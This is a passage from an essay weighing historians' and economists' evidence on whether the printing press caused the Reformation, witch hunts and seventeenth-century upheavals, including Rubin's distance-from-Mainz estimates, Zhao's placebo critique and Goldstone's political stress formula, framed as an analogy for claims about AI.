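The title of Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* has misled people, as she expected. She explains in her preface that it refers to "an agent not to *the* agent", and still less to the only agent of change in Western Europe. She had considered naming the early printer, whom she regarded as the book's true protagonist, but she chose the press, partly because that would make the book easier to catalogue.

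The preface also says that her aim in disputing explanations that listed many causes was to explain why "many variables, long present, began to interact in new ways", not to replace the list with printing. This is a claim about the interaction, k, rather than c, the effect of print alone. *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) quotes a 1977 lecture in which she said more plainly that the impact of printing "ought to be considered among the causes" of the Reformation and of modern science.

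Eisenstein added that readers should give little weight to disclaimers in a preface unless the rest of the book bears them out, and some readers thought her book did not bear out its own. Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, a page of reading notes, records the main complaints from the historian Anthony Grafton's 1980 review. He objected that she had worked from other scholars' books rather than archives, that the vigour of her argument distorted facts, and that she played down how far texts could circulate in stable form before printing. The last complaint matters most for measuring print's effect, because the more reliable manuscripts already were, the less the press changed.

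### Johns on who made print trustworthy

Johns, a historian of science at the University of Chicago, attacked the idea of fixity in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argued that early printed books were often unreliable and that Eisenstein had credited the press with a fixity that people had to work hard to achieve. In his view, printing preserves a text only when people use the press in particular ways.

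Eisenstein used the work of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe to illustrate what print could do for science, and Johns asked how Tycho had managed it. According to The Austin Chronicle's review of *The Nature of the Book*, Tycho worked from a castle that was also his observatory, printed his observations there and delivered copies by hand to noblemen and universities. He kept his books reliable by controlling every step from writing to distribution, which few authors could afford to do. Rogue publishers made sloppy copies of Galileo's drawings of the moon and sold them across Europe, and reliable editions were very hard to find for the rest of the century.

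Most of the book is about seventeenth-century London, where groups had to do for ordinary authors what Tycho did for himself. The Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who had the right to print what. The Royal Society, the scientific society founded in 1660, adopted the idea and kept its own register of discoveries, with the discoverer's name and the date. Whiki's *Johns 1998* describes another of its practices, perusal, in which one or two members read a new book, summarized or translated it, and reported back at a later meeting. The other members relied on their judgement. A passage of Johns's book reproduced in *the royal society and the profession of knowledge* adds two remedies. A society could license books, so that its approval marked them as credible, or it could publish a learned journal under rules that limited what printers and booksellers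 could do.

The Reformation also supplies evidence for Johns. Luther was working to make print trustworthy more than a century before the Royal Society was founded. In 1524 he began marking his authorized editions with elaborate woodcut emblems that were difficult to copy. The next year he complained that printers stole from one another and issued his works so hastily that he no longer recognized them, as Bagchi reports in *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion*.

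Yet the movement spread despite the bad copies. A townsman could still understand a garbled pamphlet's claim that the pope was a fraud, whereas an astronomer needed every digit in a table to be right. Even if Johns is entirely right about fixity, his argument doesn't affect the case for dissemination, which probably matters more for revolt. His argument is more relevant to the rise of science than to the wars.

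### The exchange of 2002

In February 2002 the *American Historical Review* published a forum on the dispute. In his introduction, "How Revolutionary Was the Print Revolution?", Grafton wrote that nobody had done more than Eisenstein to shape the new history of the book, and he recommended the exchange as a chance to watch historians of different generations and training at work.

Eisenstein went first in the forum. According to Williams, she recalled that when she began, everyone called the consequences of printing important but nobody had said what they were. She complained that some scholars, Johns in particular, now treated the move from handwritten to printed books as if it had no consequences. She had earlier called his book "impressive and challenging" in a review, and she also said in the forum that they agreed more than some reviewers had noticed. But she accused him of conflating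 the first print shops of the fifteenth century with the industrial printing of the nineteenth, which she said made the original revolution unrecognizable.

Johns replied that he, too, considered the beginning of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history. He had meant his book to supplement Eisenstein's, not replace it. But he thought her approach had shortcomings that were hard to fix from within, because it had trouble accommodating newer research, such as studies of how people read. He offered what he called a draft manifesto for a different way of understanding print's importance. In his book, he had objected that printing, as Eisenstein described it, "stands outside history" and has properties whose origin she never explains.

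Eisenstein's reply ended the exchange, but the argument continued. Johns (2006), reviewing a book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, still described uniformity, quantity and easy access as things communities had achieved with the press, rather than things it supplied from the start. He agreed with McKitterick that many effects usually credited to Gutenberg developed fully only much later, in a sequence that runs to the mid-nineteenth century. He also admitted that Eisenstein's critics had yet to produce a general history to rival hers.

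If dependable, uniform print came as late as Johns and McKitterick think, it cannot help explain what happened in Germany in the 1520s, though it might if Eisenstein's earlier date is right.

### Pamphlets and sermons

Two decades before Eisenstein's book, Febvre and Martin rejected the idea that the printing press caused the Reformation. They treated the press as one factor among several and gave more weight to the shift from Latin to everyday languages. On their account, the rise of these languages broke up the common Latin culture of educated Europe, and printing consolidated the result. The German church historian Bernd Moeller took the opposite view, with the slogan "without printing, no Reformation". The historian A. G. Dickens mocked such claims as "Justification by Print Alone", a play on Luther's doctrine that people are saved by faith alone.

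The main reason for doubt is that few people could read. Bagchi puts literacy in the German-speaking lands at probably about 5 percent, though some estimates are as high as 10. Most people must have heard the new teaching rather than read it, from pulpits and street preachers, in arguments at inns, and in plays and songs. Robert Scribner, the historian most closely associated with this view, collected the biographies of 176 Protestant preachers active in Germany up to about 1550. They were exceptionally well educated, but more than 40 percent came from poor or artisan families, which meant many could explain learned arguments to ordinary people in familiar terms.

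Historians may also have overestimated how much printers produced. They estimate output from the copies that survive in libraries, and collectors were more likely to keep a pamphlet by Luther than one by an obscure opponent. By around 1990, many historians of the Reformation were sceptical about the role of print.

Bagchi thinks it went too far. Printers produced about 6 million pamphlets in the early 1520s for a population of about 12 million. Bagchi repeats an estimate that this comes to 20 for each literate person, which implies a literacy rate of only 2.5 percent. At 5 percent it would be ten each, still a great many. Either more people could read than historians have assumed, or readers were passing on what they read, and probably both. Literate people read pamphlets aloud to neighbours, and in Basel some drinkers preached from books in the pub. Many pamphlets were printed sermons.

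It makes little sense to ask whether the Reformation owed more to print or to preaching. When a preacher took an argument from a pamphlet and repeated it to 300 listeners, the contributions of press and preacher could not be separated, just as those of mixing the mortar and laying the bricks cannot be in Lewontin's wall. Scribner's evidence shows how the message reached people who couldn't read, but not that preachers would have had the same message in as many towns in the same few years without presses.

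Catholic authorities at the time also banned unauthorized preaching, but they had separate reasons for fearing print. Johann Cochlaeus, one of Luther's opponents, warned that a heretical book could corrupt an unwary reader fifty years after it appeared, and he cited the influence of John Wycliffe and Jan Hus on Luther. His warning resembles Eisenstein's idea of fixity, but his example partly undercuts that idea, because Wycliffe and Hus both died before Gutenberg printed anything and their writings first survived in handwritten copies.

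### The Church as the printers' best customer

In *Print and the Reformation* (2017), the historian Andrew Pettegree writes that the natural affinity between print and Protestantism is "far more often assumed than demonstrated". For its first seventy years, the printing industry depended heavily on the Catholic Church. Scholars welcomed the invention, but there were too few of them to buy what the presses produced. Unsold copies piled up, and most early printers went bankrupt. The survivors relied more and more on Church and state. Half of the books published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, service books or devotional works.

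Indulgence certificates were even better business because they were single sheets, printed on one side, for one customer who paid cash. Leading printers in Leipzig, Augsburg, Basel and Nuremberg worked on the St Peter's indulgence of 1515, the campaign that provoked Luther. Pettegree names four of these printers, all of whom were printing for Luther four years later. One was Melchior Lotter of Leipzig, who had also published the first Catholic attack on Luther.

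It is hard to tell from Wittenberg's history whether the growth of printing caused the Reformation or resulted from it. The town had no press before 1502, and between then and 1516 five printers in succession published 123 books, about eight a year. From 1517 to 1546 the town's publishers issued at least 2,721, about ninety a year, and a third of them were Luther's writings. Luther persuaded Lotter to send a son to Wittenberg with better type, and the painter Lucas Cranach designed title pages that made Wittenberg pamphlets easy to recognize on a stall. Luther wrote short works in German that a printer in another city could reset and have on sale in two days. In Pettegree's account, Luther made Wittenberg a centre of printing. A historian who noticed only that Protestant towns had busy presses could easily mistake some of the Reformation's effects for its causes.

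The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass studies the period through its small printing jobs. He points out that printers print sheets of paper, not books, and that even in 1907 books made up only 14 percent of the value of British print production. The first dated text that survives from Gutenberg's press is an indulgence, and Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 copies. In 1499–1500 one printer produced 142,950 indulgences for the monastery of Montserrat, when an ordinary edition of a book rarely passed a thousand copies. The indulgences had blanks for a name and a date, which a clerk filled in by hand. By 1515 Henry VIII's government was using similar printed forms to collect a war tax.

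Stallybrass concludes that print's effects were even more revolutionary than Eisenstein claimed, but that they came mainly through printed forms such as indulgences, not books. Eisenstein had said in 1968 that Gutenberg's indulgences deserved at least as much attention as his Bibles, so the two disagree less than this suggests. The forms matter to the argument about upheaval because presses let the Church sell indulgences on a scale that gave Luther something to protest about, and then spread his protest.

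Drimmer argues that a market for printed books already existed, because German businessmen would hardly have invested large sums without one. The bankruptcies Pettegree describes suggest that many of them did. The two views are partly compatible, because there were readers before the press, but too few for the number of copies printers produced. Bagchi adds that cheap pamphlets gave people a reason to learn to read, so print created some of its own demand.

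More broadly, Drimmer objects to the slogan that the press "democratized knowledge", which promoters of AI like to repeat. If the slogan refers to pressing images or letters onto a surface, people in ancient Mesopotamia already did that with cylinder seals. If it refers to the larger number of books, that let more people buy a commodity, which is different from gaining political power. And much of what the presses printed was not knowledge. These are good objections to a slogan about benefits, but they do not address the claim that printing made a large difference, good or bad.

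### The claims in causal terms

Much of the dispute becomes easier to follow when each claim is put in the vocabulary of causes and interactions.

| Who | Claim about print | Kind of causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein, on standardization and fixity | Printing makes texts uniform and lasting | Close to an independent cause, but of changes in texts |
| Eisenstein, in the preface | Long-standing factors began to interact in new ways | Interaction |
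| Johns | Communities made print uniform and trustworthy | Effect depends on institutions |
| Moeller | No printing, no Reformation | Necessary condition |
| Febvre and Martin | One factor among several | Contributing cause with a modest effect |
| Scribner | Most people heard the message | Small direct effect, indirect effect left open |
| Pettegree | Luther and the printers had to build their alliance | Effect depends on particular people and customers |
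| Stallybrass | Blank forms changed how Church and state worked | Large effect that depends on institutions |
| Drimmer | Presses did not "democratize knowledge" | Denies that print was sufficient, and that its effect was democratic |

None of these historians treats print as an independent cause of war or revolt. Eisenstein comes closest, but the change she attributes most directly to the press is in books themselves. Two steps lead from the press to upheaval. First, presses make texts plentiful, uniform and lasting, which might happen almost anywhere with paper and customers. Second, those texts help to break up a Church or start a war, and in her preface Eisenstein treats this outcome as dependent on what else was present. Writers who cite her to show that AI will bring turmoil are often as confident about the second step as they should be only about the first.

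Moeller's slogan sounds like the boldest claim in the table, but it is compatible with printing having been a pure amplifier. An amplifier can be necessary, as with the yellow fever virus. Even if there could have been no Reformation without printing, it does not follow that printing would have split a healthier Church.

Johns, Pettegree and Stallybrass all make print's effects depend on circumstances, but they do not quite support the amplifier view, which holds that the damage comes mainly where there is fragility. The indulgence trade grew so large because the Church had a well-organized network of preachers and clerks that could distribute certificates by the hundred thousand, so at least in this respect its organization made print more disruptive. On Johns's account, strong institutions made print more reliable, which presumably helped societies cope with it, but the cases he studies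 concern stolen discoveries and corrupt texts, not mass violence. To show that print amplified fragility, a historian would have to compare its effects in weak and strong states, and none of the three set out to do that.

### Facts and emphasis

Eisenstein and Johns disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Eisenstein mostly compares early printed books with manuscripts, while Johns mostly compares them with modern paperbacks. A book printed in 1520 was fixed by the first standard and unreliable by the second, so both can be right about the same book. They also concentrate on different periods. The revolution Eisenstein describes was well under way by 1500, while Johns's best evidence comes from London after 1600. Both say the coming of print was among the most important events in Western history.

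Historians disagree over whether print's stability came mostly from the technology or from the people who policed it, and evidence could settle that. If the technology was the main cause, books from cities with weak guilds and no learned societies should have been nearly as reliable as those from cities with strong ones. Scholars can also answer Grafton's question about manuscripts, text by text, by measuring how much the surviving copies differ.

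Febvre and Martin's disagreement with Moeller is harder to define. "One factor among several" and "without printing, no Reformation" can both be true, because more than one factor may have been necessary. They conflict only if Febvre and Martin meant that something like the Reformation would probably have happened without the press, at about the same time and on a similar scale. Descriptions of surviving printed books can't test that claim. Testing it requires comparing places that had presses with similar places that did not, which is difficult because religious demand could bring presses to a town, as Wittenberg shows.

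## What city-level data on print show

Economists have used data from hundreds of towns to try to work out whether presses made places Protestant or were drawn to places that already were, because the history of a single town cannot show which. They have recorded which cities had presses, what the presses printed and when each city left the Catholic Church, and they have looked for historical accidents that gave some cities more printing than others.

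### Why a simple comparison fails

Febvre and Martin thought it ridiculous to call the Reformation the child of the printing press. The economist Jared Rubin tested the idea in *Printing and Protestants* (2012), using data on 756 cities in Central and Western Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500. In the raw data, cities with early presses were slightly less likely to be Protestant by 1600 (30%) than the others (35%).

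Among cities of at least 10,000 people, however, 25% of those with presses turned Protestant, compared with 17% of those without. Among smaller cities, the two groups hardly differed. The overall comparison is misleading because big cities were much more likely to have a press and, in this sample, less likely to turn Protestant. But the gap among big cities could easily be due to chance.

City size is one confounder, a factor that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. Printers also settled where they could sell books, often in towns with a bishop or a university, and bishops resisted Luther. Literacy may have had the opposite effect, since readers would attract a printer and might also have welcomed Luther's pamphlets. If towns with many readers would have turned Protestant anyway, a simple comparison overstates the effect of the press.

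Historians know which cities had bishops, so Rubin could adjust for this with a regression, a method that compares cities while holding their measured differences constant. He also adjusted for population, universities, access to water, political status, region and the distance to Wittenberg and to Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. After these adjustments, having a press made almost no difference to whether a city was Protestant in 1530 and a modest difference later. But he could not adjust for literacy in 1450, because nobody has reliable figures for it.

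### Distance from Mainz

If the emperor had handed out presses by lottery, the cities that got them would have been like the others on average, even in literacy. An instrumental variable substitutes for the lottery. It is a factor that influences the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Rubin used distance from Mainz. Printing spread outward from the town because the first printers were Gutenberg's partners and apprentices, and only a small circle knew which alloy to use for the type. Rubin estimates that doubling a city's distance from Mainz made it 12 or 13 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, other things being equal.

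Invented figures show how the method works. Suppose 60% of cities near Mainz have presses and 50% turn Protestant, while both figures are 40% for distant cities. If being near Mainz affects conversion only by making a press more likely, then 20 extra presses per hundred cities produced 10 extra conversions. A press therefore raised a city's chance of converting by 10/20, or 50 percentage points. The method compares near cities with distant ones, rather than cities with presses to cities without them, so the estimate isn't biased by the fact that readers and bishops attracted printers.

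The estimate assumes that nearness to Mainz affected conversion only through presses. If 5 of the 10 extra conversions per hundred among cities near Mainz had another cause, the true effect of presses would be 25 points instead of 50. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction, and they cannot test it directly. Rubin checked it indirectly and found no clear relationship between distance from Mainz and whether a city had a bishop, governed itself under the emperor, stood on water or was growing. This makes those traits less of a concern, but literacy could still have varied with distance.

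The table gives his estimates of how many percentage points having a press by 1500 added to a city's chance of being Protestant. The last column is the 95% confidence interval implied by his standard errors, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data if the method is sound.

| Protestant by | Cities compared | Ordinary regression | With the instrument | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 200 | 0.1 | 52.1 | 33 to 71 |
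| 1560 | 361 | 9.4 | 43.6 | 19 to 68 |
| 1600 | 316 | 11.0 | 28.7 | 1 to 56 |

For 1530, using the instrument raises the estimated effect from zero to 52 points. Rubin argues that the Church was one of the largest early users of print, so places under strong Church influence had presses but were slow to convert, which hid the effect of the press. He is probably right about the direction of the error, given how much early printers depended on the Church. Its size is harder to believe, because the ordinary regression already adjusts for bishops and universities. Some other, unmeasured kind of Church influence would have to be hiding nearly the whole effect.

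The estimate for 1600 is much less certain. Its range extends almost to zero, and it does not differ significantly from the ordinary estimate of 11 points in a standard test. When Rubin used a different statistical model, the estimate became negative, though not significantly so. The published article, Rubin (2014), leads with the claim that an early press made a city at least 29 points more likely to be Protestant by 1600, but "at least" is too strong given the working paper's figures.

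These estimates also measure the effect of presses in cities, mostly smaller ones, that had a press because Mainz was close. Cologne was so large that it would surely have had a press wherever Gutenberg had lived, so the instrument provides little information about the effect of presses there.

### Why the effect shrinks

Rubin gives several reasons for the decline from 52 points to 29. Many cities that had no press in 1500 acquired one later, so the comparison group gradually came to include more cities with printing. Politics came to matter more, and from the middle of the century the Catholic Church campaigned to win cities back.

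Presses may instead have mainly affected which cities converted first. About 33% of German-speaking cities were Protestant in 1530 and 71% in 1600. Among cities that had printed religious pamphlets by 1530, 43% were Protestant that year, compared with 30% of those that had printed none, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. In the last four decades of the century, the shares for these two groups were almost equal, at 72% and 71%.

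If late converters were simply catching up, print brought many conversions forward without adding much to their eventual number. But the later spread of presses would produce the same pattern, so Rubin's data can't show whether print added many conversions or mainly hastened them. That distinction matters for judging whether a new technology will create a crisis or hasten one that is already coming. The three ranges also overlap so much that part of the decline may be noise.

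### Zhao's objection

In *Rethinking "Distance From"* (2023), the economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao argues that distance from Mainz is a bad instrument, as is the better-known distance from Wittenberg. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann used distance from Wittenberg in 2009 to estimate Protestantism's effect on literacy and prosperity. They reasoned that Luther's ideas spread outward from his town, much as Rubin thought printing spread from Mainz.

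Distance does not seem to have held Luther's ideas back. Zhao found 63 European cities that printed Luther by 1530, and their distance from Wittenberg did not predict the year they started. By the end of 1517, two months after he circulated his theses, printers had published him in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Landshut, and in Basel, near the far border of the Empire.

She then looked at 904 editions of Luther's pamphlets. Presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg, about as far away as Cologne or Augsburg, printed almost half of them. When the same pamphlet was printed both within and beyond 400 kilometres, the more distant printing came only about a month later on average.

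This is strong evidence that Luther's ideas reached printers quickly, but every city in these tests had a press. A single copy could reach Basel within weeks, but carting thousands of copies overland cost enough to leave a town without a press short of cheap pamphlets. Zhao accepts that the surviving records can't measure a city's total access to Protestant ideas, in print and by word of mouth.

Zhao next ran placebo tests on a finding by Davide Cantoni, another economist, that German cities nearer to Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant by 1600. She reran his regression 25 times, each time replacing Wittenberg with another place. Distance from 24 of the 25 places also predicted Protestantism at conventional levels of statistical significance. They included an arbitrary point in the Black Forest and Trier, which she chose because Karl Marx was born there. In these regressions, cities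 closer to Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs, were also more likely to be Protestant. So were cities closer to Rome, and the standardized effect of distance from Rome was more than three times that of distance from Wittenberg.

The explanation is that places near Wittenberg are also near Leipzig and far from Geneva, so anything that varies smoothly across a map will be correlated with distance from almost any point on it. Zhao used simulations to find out how often this would mislead a researcher. She scattered 1,000 towns at random over a square, made an outcome depend entirely on location, and then tested whether the outcome was related to distance from an irrelevant point. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time.

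| What really determined the outcome | How often the irrelevant point looked significant |
|---|---|
| Distance from one other place | 94% |
| Distance from the nearest of 10 places | 88% |
| Distance from the nearest of 50 places | 68% |
| Being on one side of a line, such as a river | 97% |

Measuring distance from a different city can also reverse a study's conclusions. Becker and Woessmann's data imply that Protestantism raised literacy if the instrument is distance from Wittenberg, lowered it if the instrument is distance from Rome, and had no clear effect if it is distance from Vienna.

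### Does the objection reach Mainz?

The placebo tests and simulations replace Wittenberg or an imaginary town, not Mainz. Zhao's main argument against Mainz is historical. By 1480 more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries had presses, so she sees no reason to think that distance from Mainz still affected which cities had one in 1500. That seems too quick, because more than three quarters of the cities in Rubin's sample had no press in 1500. Every region may have had printers while small towns near Mainz were still more likely than small towns elsewhere to have a press.

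The simulations also make it easier for an irrelevant centre to look significant than Rubin's analysis does. In Zhao's imaginary country the outcome follows location exactly, with no random variation, so a test on 1,000 towns will detect even a weak correlation. Rubin had at most 361 cities and adjusted for region and for distance from two other centres. And when Zhao included the true centre in her regressions, the irrelevant one never looked significant. A useful check would therefore be to repeat the first step of Rubin's analysis with Prague or the point in the Black Forest alongside Mainz. If only Mainz still predicted which cities had presses, that step would be much more credible.

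Even then, the exclusion restriction would remain a problem, because the instrument, distance from Mainz, is not very powerful. Suppose that doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of turning Protestant by just 3 points for reasons unrelated to printing. Since doubling the distance lowers the chance of a press by only about 13 points, the method would overstate the effect of a press by roughly 3/13, or 23 points, which is most of the estimate for 1600. The error could also go the other way, because Mainz was an archbishop's seat and stayed Catholic, so its neighbours may have been under more pressure to stay Catholic too.

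Economists judge the strength of an instrument by its F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts the suspected cause. Rubin's F-statistics are between 11 and 14.5, above the traditional threshold of 10 but far below the threshold of 100 in a more recent standard cited by Zhao.

Zhao thanks Rubin, Cantoni, Becker and Woessmann for comments on her paper, and none of them appears to have published a reply. On balance, Rubin's results make it somewhat more likely that early presses helped the Reformation spread, but I would put little weight on the 52-point figure or any of the other figures.

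### When a printer died

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied a different question, whether competition between printers changed what they printed and what happened next. They used printers' deaths, which do not depend on a city's location.

The data come from a catalogue of all known books and pamphlets printed in Europe between 1454 and 1600. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017), an earlier draft, counts more than 295,000 editions from over 200 cities and concentrates on German-speaking cities for the Reformation. Nearly 40% of cities with printing had a single firm, and firms in the other cities often agreed not to compete. A full set of equipment cost between four and ten years of a skilled worker's wages, which kept newcomers out. When a master printer died, these agreements tended to collapse and new firms entered the market. The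 timing of printers' deaths did not depend on their city's religious mood, so deaths shortly before 1517 gave some cities more competition than others almost at random, just as Luther's ideas arrived.

Competition among printers plausibly mattered because printing Luther's work was profitable but risky. City councils were important customers and were at first hostile to the reformers. A city usually had one printer who did the council's work, and he had good reason to avoid printing Luther's, while his rivals had less to lose. In Strasbourg, all five major firms printed Protestant works, including one run by a committed Catholic.

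Dittmar and Seabold had to classify thousands of works by authors whose religion was unrecorded to measure how Protestant a city's output was. They trained a statistical model on the titles of works by 459 authors whose religion was known. Phrases such as "sermon on the" indicated a Protestant author and "sacrament of the altar" a Catholic one. The model classified 86% of the known authors correctly.

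One additional printing firm cut a city's book prices by 25% within a decade, according to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019). Prices overall were falling by 1.7% a year, or about 16% over ten years. Cities with more competing firms in 1517 later printed more Protestant material, and cities with more Protestant material were more likely to pass Reformation laws, which changed church services and set up public schools.

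*Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, an earlier paper (Dittmar and Seabold 2015), bears most directly on amplification. It found that competition among printers made the most difference in cities whose governments had the least legal autonomy from feudal lords. None of the historians in the debate over Eisenstein's book had measured an interaction between printing and political institutions.

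It is less clear that these cities were fragile. A self-governing city could invite a reforming preacher whenever its council wanted one, and in Rubin's data such cities were considerably more likely to turn Protestant. People in a city under a lord had fewer ways to press for change, so cheap pamphlets may have made more difference there. That could be called brittleness, but a city under a powerful prince could equally be called more stable than a self-governing one full of quarrelling guilds. A law that founds schools is also not a catastrophe. The finding shows that print's effect depended on politics, but it doesn't establish that print did the most harm where society was weakest.

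It also concerns the effect of one more competitor in a city that already had printing. That effect might be much larger or smaller than the effect of the first press.

### Princes watching their neighbours

In *Adopting a New Religion*, Cantoni (2012) argues that territorial rulers decided whether their lands became Protestant. For much of the sixteenth century, nobody knew whether the emperor would tolerate Protestantism, so a prince who converted alone took a serious risk, though a smaller one if a strong neighbour had already converted. Cantoni found that the dates at which German territories introduced the Reformation fit this account. He concludes that the calculations of local lords explain the spread of Protestantism better than the supply of preachers or of knowledge about the new faith.

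Zhao's placebo tests weaken this argument too. Cantoni found that distance from Wittenberg mattered and inferred that conversion spread outward from Saxony, whose elector protected Luther. But distance from cities outside Saxony predicts Protestantism just as well. Zhao adds that the elector's lands were intermingled with those of another Saxon duke, who was fiercely Catholic and a military threat, so territories close to one were also close to the other. Rulers may still have feared to act alone, but the evidence that this explains which territories became Protestant is weaker than it looked.

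Printers' competition mattered most in the cities that lords controlled most tightly, which is puzzling if lords made the decision. Part of the explanation may be that Cantoni dates the decision of a whole territory, while Dittmar and Seabold record the laws of single cities, which could differ within the same territory. A lord may also have paid attention to his towns' demands, which pamphlets could create, though the strength of his neighbours could determine whether he dared to meet them.

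Zhao points out that by about 1525, when the first territories officially converted, printers in 27 cities had produced at least 778 editions of Luther's pamphlets. Every prince in Germany could have read him by then, but the princes differed in how much they stood to gain or lose by converting.

### A manual for witch-hunters

These studies all measure conversion, which was often peaceful. In *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe*, Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao (2024) studied a plainly harmful outcome, witch trials. They compared the dates of trials in 553 cities from 1400 to 1679 with the dates of new editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual from the 1480s on how to identify, try and convict witches. New editions tended to come before trials. Cities were also influenced by what neighbouring cities did.

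The order of events helps, because a trial cannot have caused an edition that came out before it. But printers reissue books when they expect to sell them, so growing fear of witches could have led to a new edition and then a trial. Following cities over time does not solve this problem, and the study has no equivalent of the printers' deaths.

The influence of neighbours suggests that reading the manual was not enough to make a court hold trials, which counts against the simplest version of Harari's claim that toxic information caused the witch hunts. It seems more likely that the book supplied a theory and a procedure, and that magistrates were more willing to use them once others nearby had done so. Trials also required willing courts, so local institutions carried out the harm as well as failing to prevent it.

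### The limits of comparing European cities

If Luther's pamphlets reached most of Germany within months, as Zhao's evidence suggests, then cities without presses were also exposed to print, though Zhao does not draw this implication. Comparing cities with and without presses therefore captures only the advantage of having a local press and misses any effect print had on all of them. Even if that advantage were zero, Moeller could still be right that there would have been no Reformation without printing. Rothman and Greenland give a similar example of a farmer who could not see the effect of yellow corn because he fed it to all his chickens.

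The cities also shared many grievances, because they all belonged to the same Church, which sold indulgences in each of their regions and had angered many of the same people. In terms of the four invented risks, these studies estimate c + k, the amount the hazard adds in a fragile country. Better instruments would make that estimate more accurate but would not show how much of the total is interaction.

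Rubin's method cannot use regions where every city made the same religious choice, so it excludes Italy, Spain, Portugal, England and Scandinavia. This is the main reason the sample shrinks from 756 cities to between 200 and 361. It also removes some useful evidence, such as Italy, where printing flourished early but cities stayed Catholic. The estimates therefore describe regions where the outcome was in doubt, and presses may have mattered more there than in places where the rulers or the Church had more control.

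Dittmar and Seabold's result on autonomy does the most to separate c from k, because it compares the effect of printing under different institutions. But all the cities were in German-speaking Europe, where even the best-governed city was part of a Church in trouble. Estimating what print would have done without that trouble requires evidence from societies that had presses but no such grievances against the Church. It would also help to study places where the grievances came before the press, such as Bohemia, where the Hussites rose against the Church a generation before Gutenberg.

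## Upheaval without print, and print without upheaval

In 1644 the Ming dynasty fell in China. In 1648 soldiers and officials in Istanbul deposed a sultan and had him killed, and the next year a court set up by the English Parliament condemned a king to death. By then England had used printing presses for more than 150 years and China had printed from carved woodblocks for more than 700, while the Ottoman Empire had no press that printed in Turkish. If these upheavals had a common cause, it was probably not print.

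### States that were already weak

The sociologist Jack Goldstone (1988) argues in *East and West in the Seventeenth Century* that all three states broke down because their populations had outgrown their harvests. He later extended this argument, now known as demographic-structural theory, to the French Revolution and other cases in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (Goldstone, 2016), first published in 1991.

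In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) recalls asking why major revolts came in waves, one in the mid-seventeenth century and another beginning in the late eighteenth. A revolution needs a weak government, a divided elite and an angry population. If these arose independently, the waves would be a coincidence, so he looked for something that could produce all three at once. He found that population had grown substantially in the half century before every major revolt between 1500 and 1900.

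The theory starts with population growth that outpaced farming. The populations of Europe and Asia recovered slowly from the plagues of the fourteenth century, then grew quickly after 1500, probably because fewer people died of infectious diseases. Two districts of Anatolia had about twice as many rural taxpayers at the end of the sixteenth century as at its start, but only 15% more wheat.

Prices rose next, and grain cost about 500% more in 1650 than in 1500 in all three countries. Economists relate money to prices with the equation MV = PQ, where M is the amount of money, V is how often each coin changes hands, P is the price level and Q is the quantity of goods sold. Many historians blamed the inflation on silver from the Americas, which increased M. Goldstone replies that the silver circulating in England grew by only about a third in the sixteenth century, and that prices levelled off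 after 1650 even though more silver was arriving than before. He attributes most of the inflation to a rise in V, as growing towns and markets made money circulate faster, while poor harvests limited Q.

Inflation ruined governments that relied on land taxes. The first Ming emperor had his tax quota carved in stone in 1385, and it stayed the same however much land farmers cleared. English gentry assessed their own estates and hardly raised the figures as rents went up, so by 1628 a parliamentary land tax was worth a sixth of what it had been in the mid-sixteenth century. Soldiers cost more every decade. Rulers turned to irregular levies and sold offices, which angered the people whose support they most needed. Goldstone still concludes that overall taxation was too low.

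Meanwhile more sons of leading families survived to adulthood and inflation enriched some newcomers, so more people wanted official posts. Governments short of money could not create enough posts, so rival factions fought over the existing ones.

| | England | Ottoman Empire | Ming China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2 million to 5 million, 1520–1640 | up 50–70% in Asia Minor, 1500–1570 | 65 million to 150 million, late 1300s to late 1500s |
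| State finances | debts above £1 million by the 1630s | from a surplus of 71 million akçes (1528) to a deficit of 44 million (1670) | a deficit every year from the 1590s |
| Elites | gentry households tripled, 1540–1640 | district commanders who kept a post for three years fell from 43% to 11% | holders of the lowest degree rose perhaps twentyfold, 1400–1600 |

Finally, rising rents and falling wages left many people poor and landless, and the young among them crowded into towns. The rebels who threatened these governments were unpaid soldiers and disaffected local officials, who recruited the poor. Peasants acting alone did not threaten any of these governments.

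Goldstone separates this build-up from the event that set off each collapse. When Scotland rebelled against Charles I in 1637, the Crown had already pledged half its ordinary revenue to creditors. The cost of the war forced the king to turn to Parliament. Goldstone calls the rebellion the occasion of the collapse rather than its crucial cause, because any other war would also have bankrupted the Crown. The rebellion was a trigger, and population growth was a structuring cause that had made the state fragile over several generations.

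### The political stress indicator

Goldstone measured this fragility with a political stress indicator. It combines the state's financial distress, competition within the elite, and "mass mobilization potential", which he calculated from real wages, the growth of towns and the share of young people in the population. As Turchin explains in *History's Lessons*, Goldstone used university enrolments as a proxy for elite competition, on the theory that more people seek degrees when good posts are scarce.

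Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, give the formula that Goldstone proposed:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Ψ is political stress, MMP is mass mobilization potential, EMP is elite mobilization potential and SFD is state fiscal distress. *Modelling Social Pressures* (Ortmans 2017) uses the ecologist Peter Turchin's version of the same product.

The model's terms multiply, so their effects interact. If each term starts at 1, stress is also 1, and doubling any one term raises stress to 2. If the effects only added up, doubling all three would give 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The formula gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so half the total comes from interaction. Goldstone likewise writes that the three conditions "must coincide" for a full-blown crisis.

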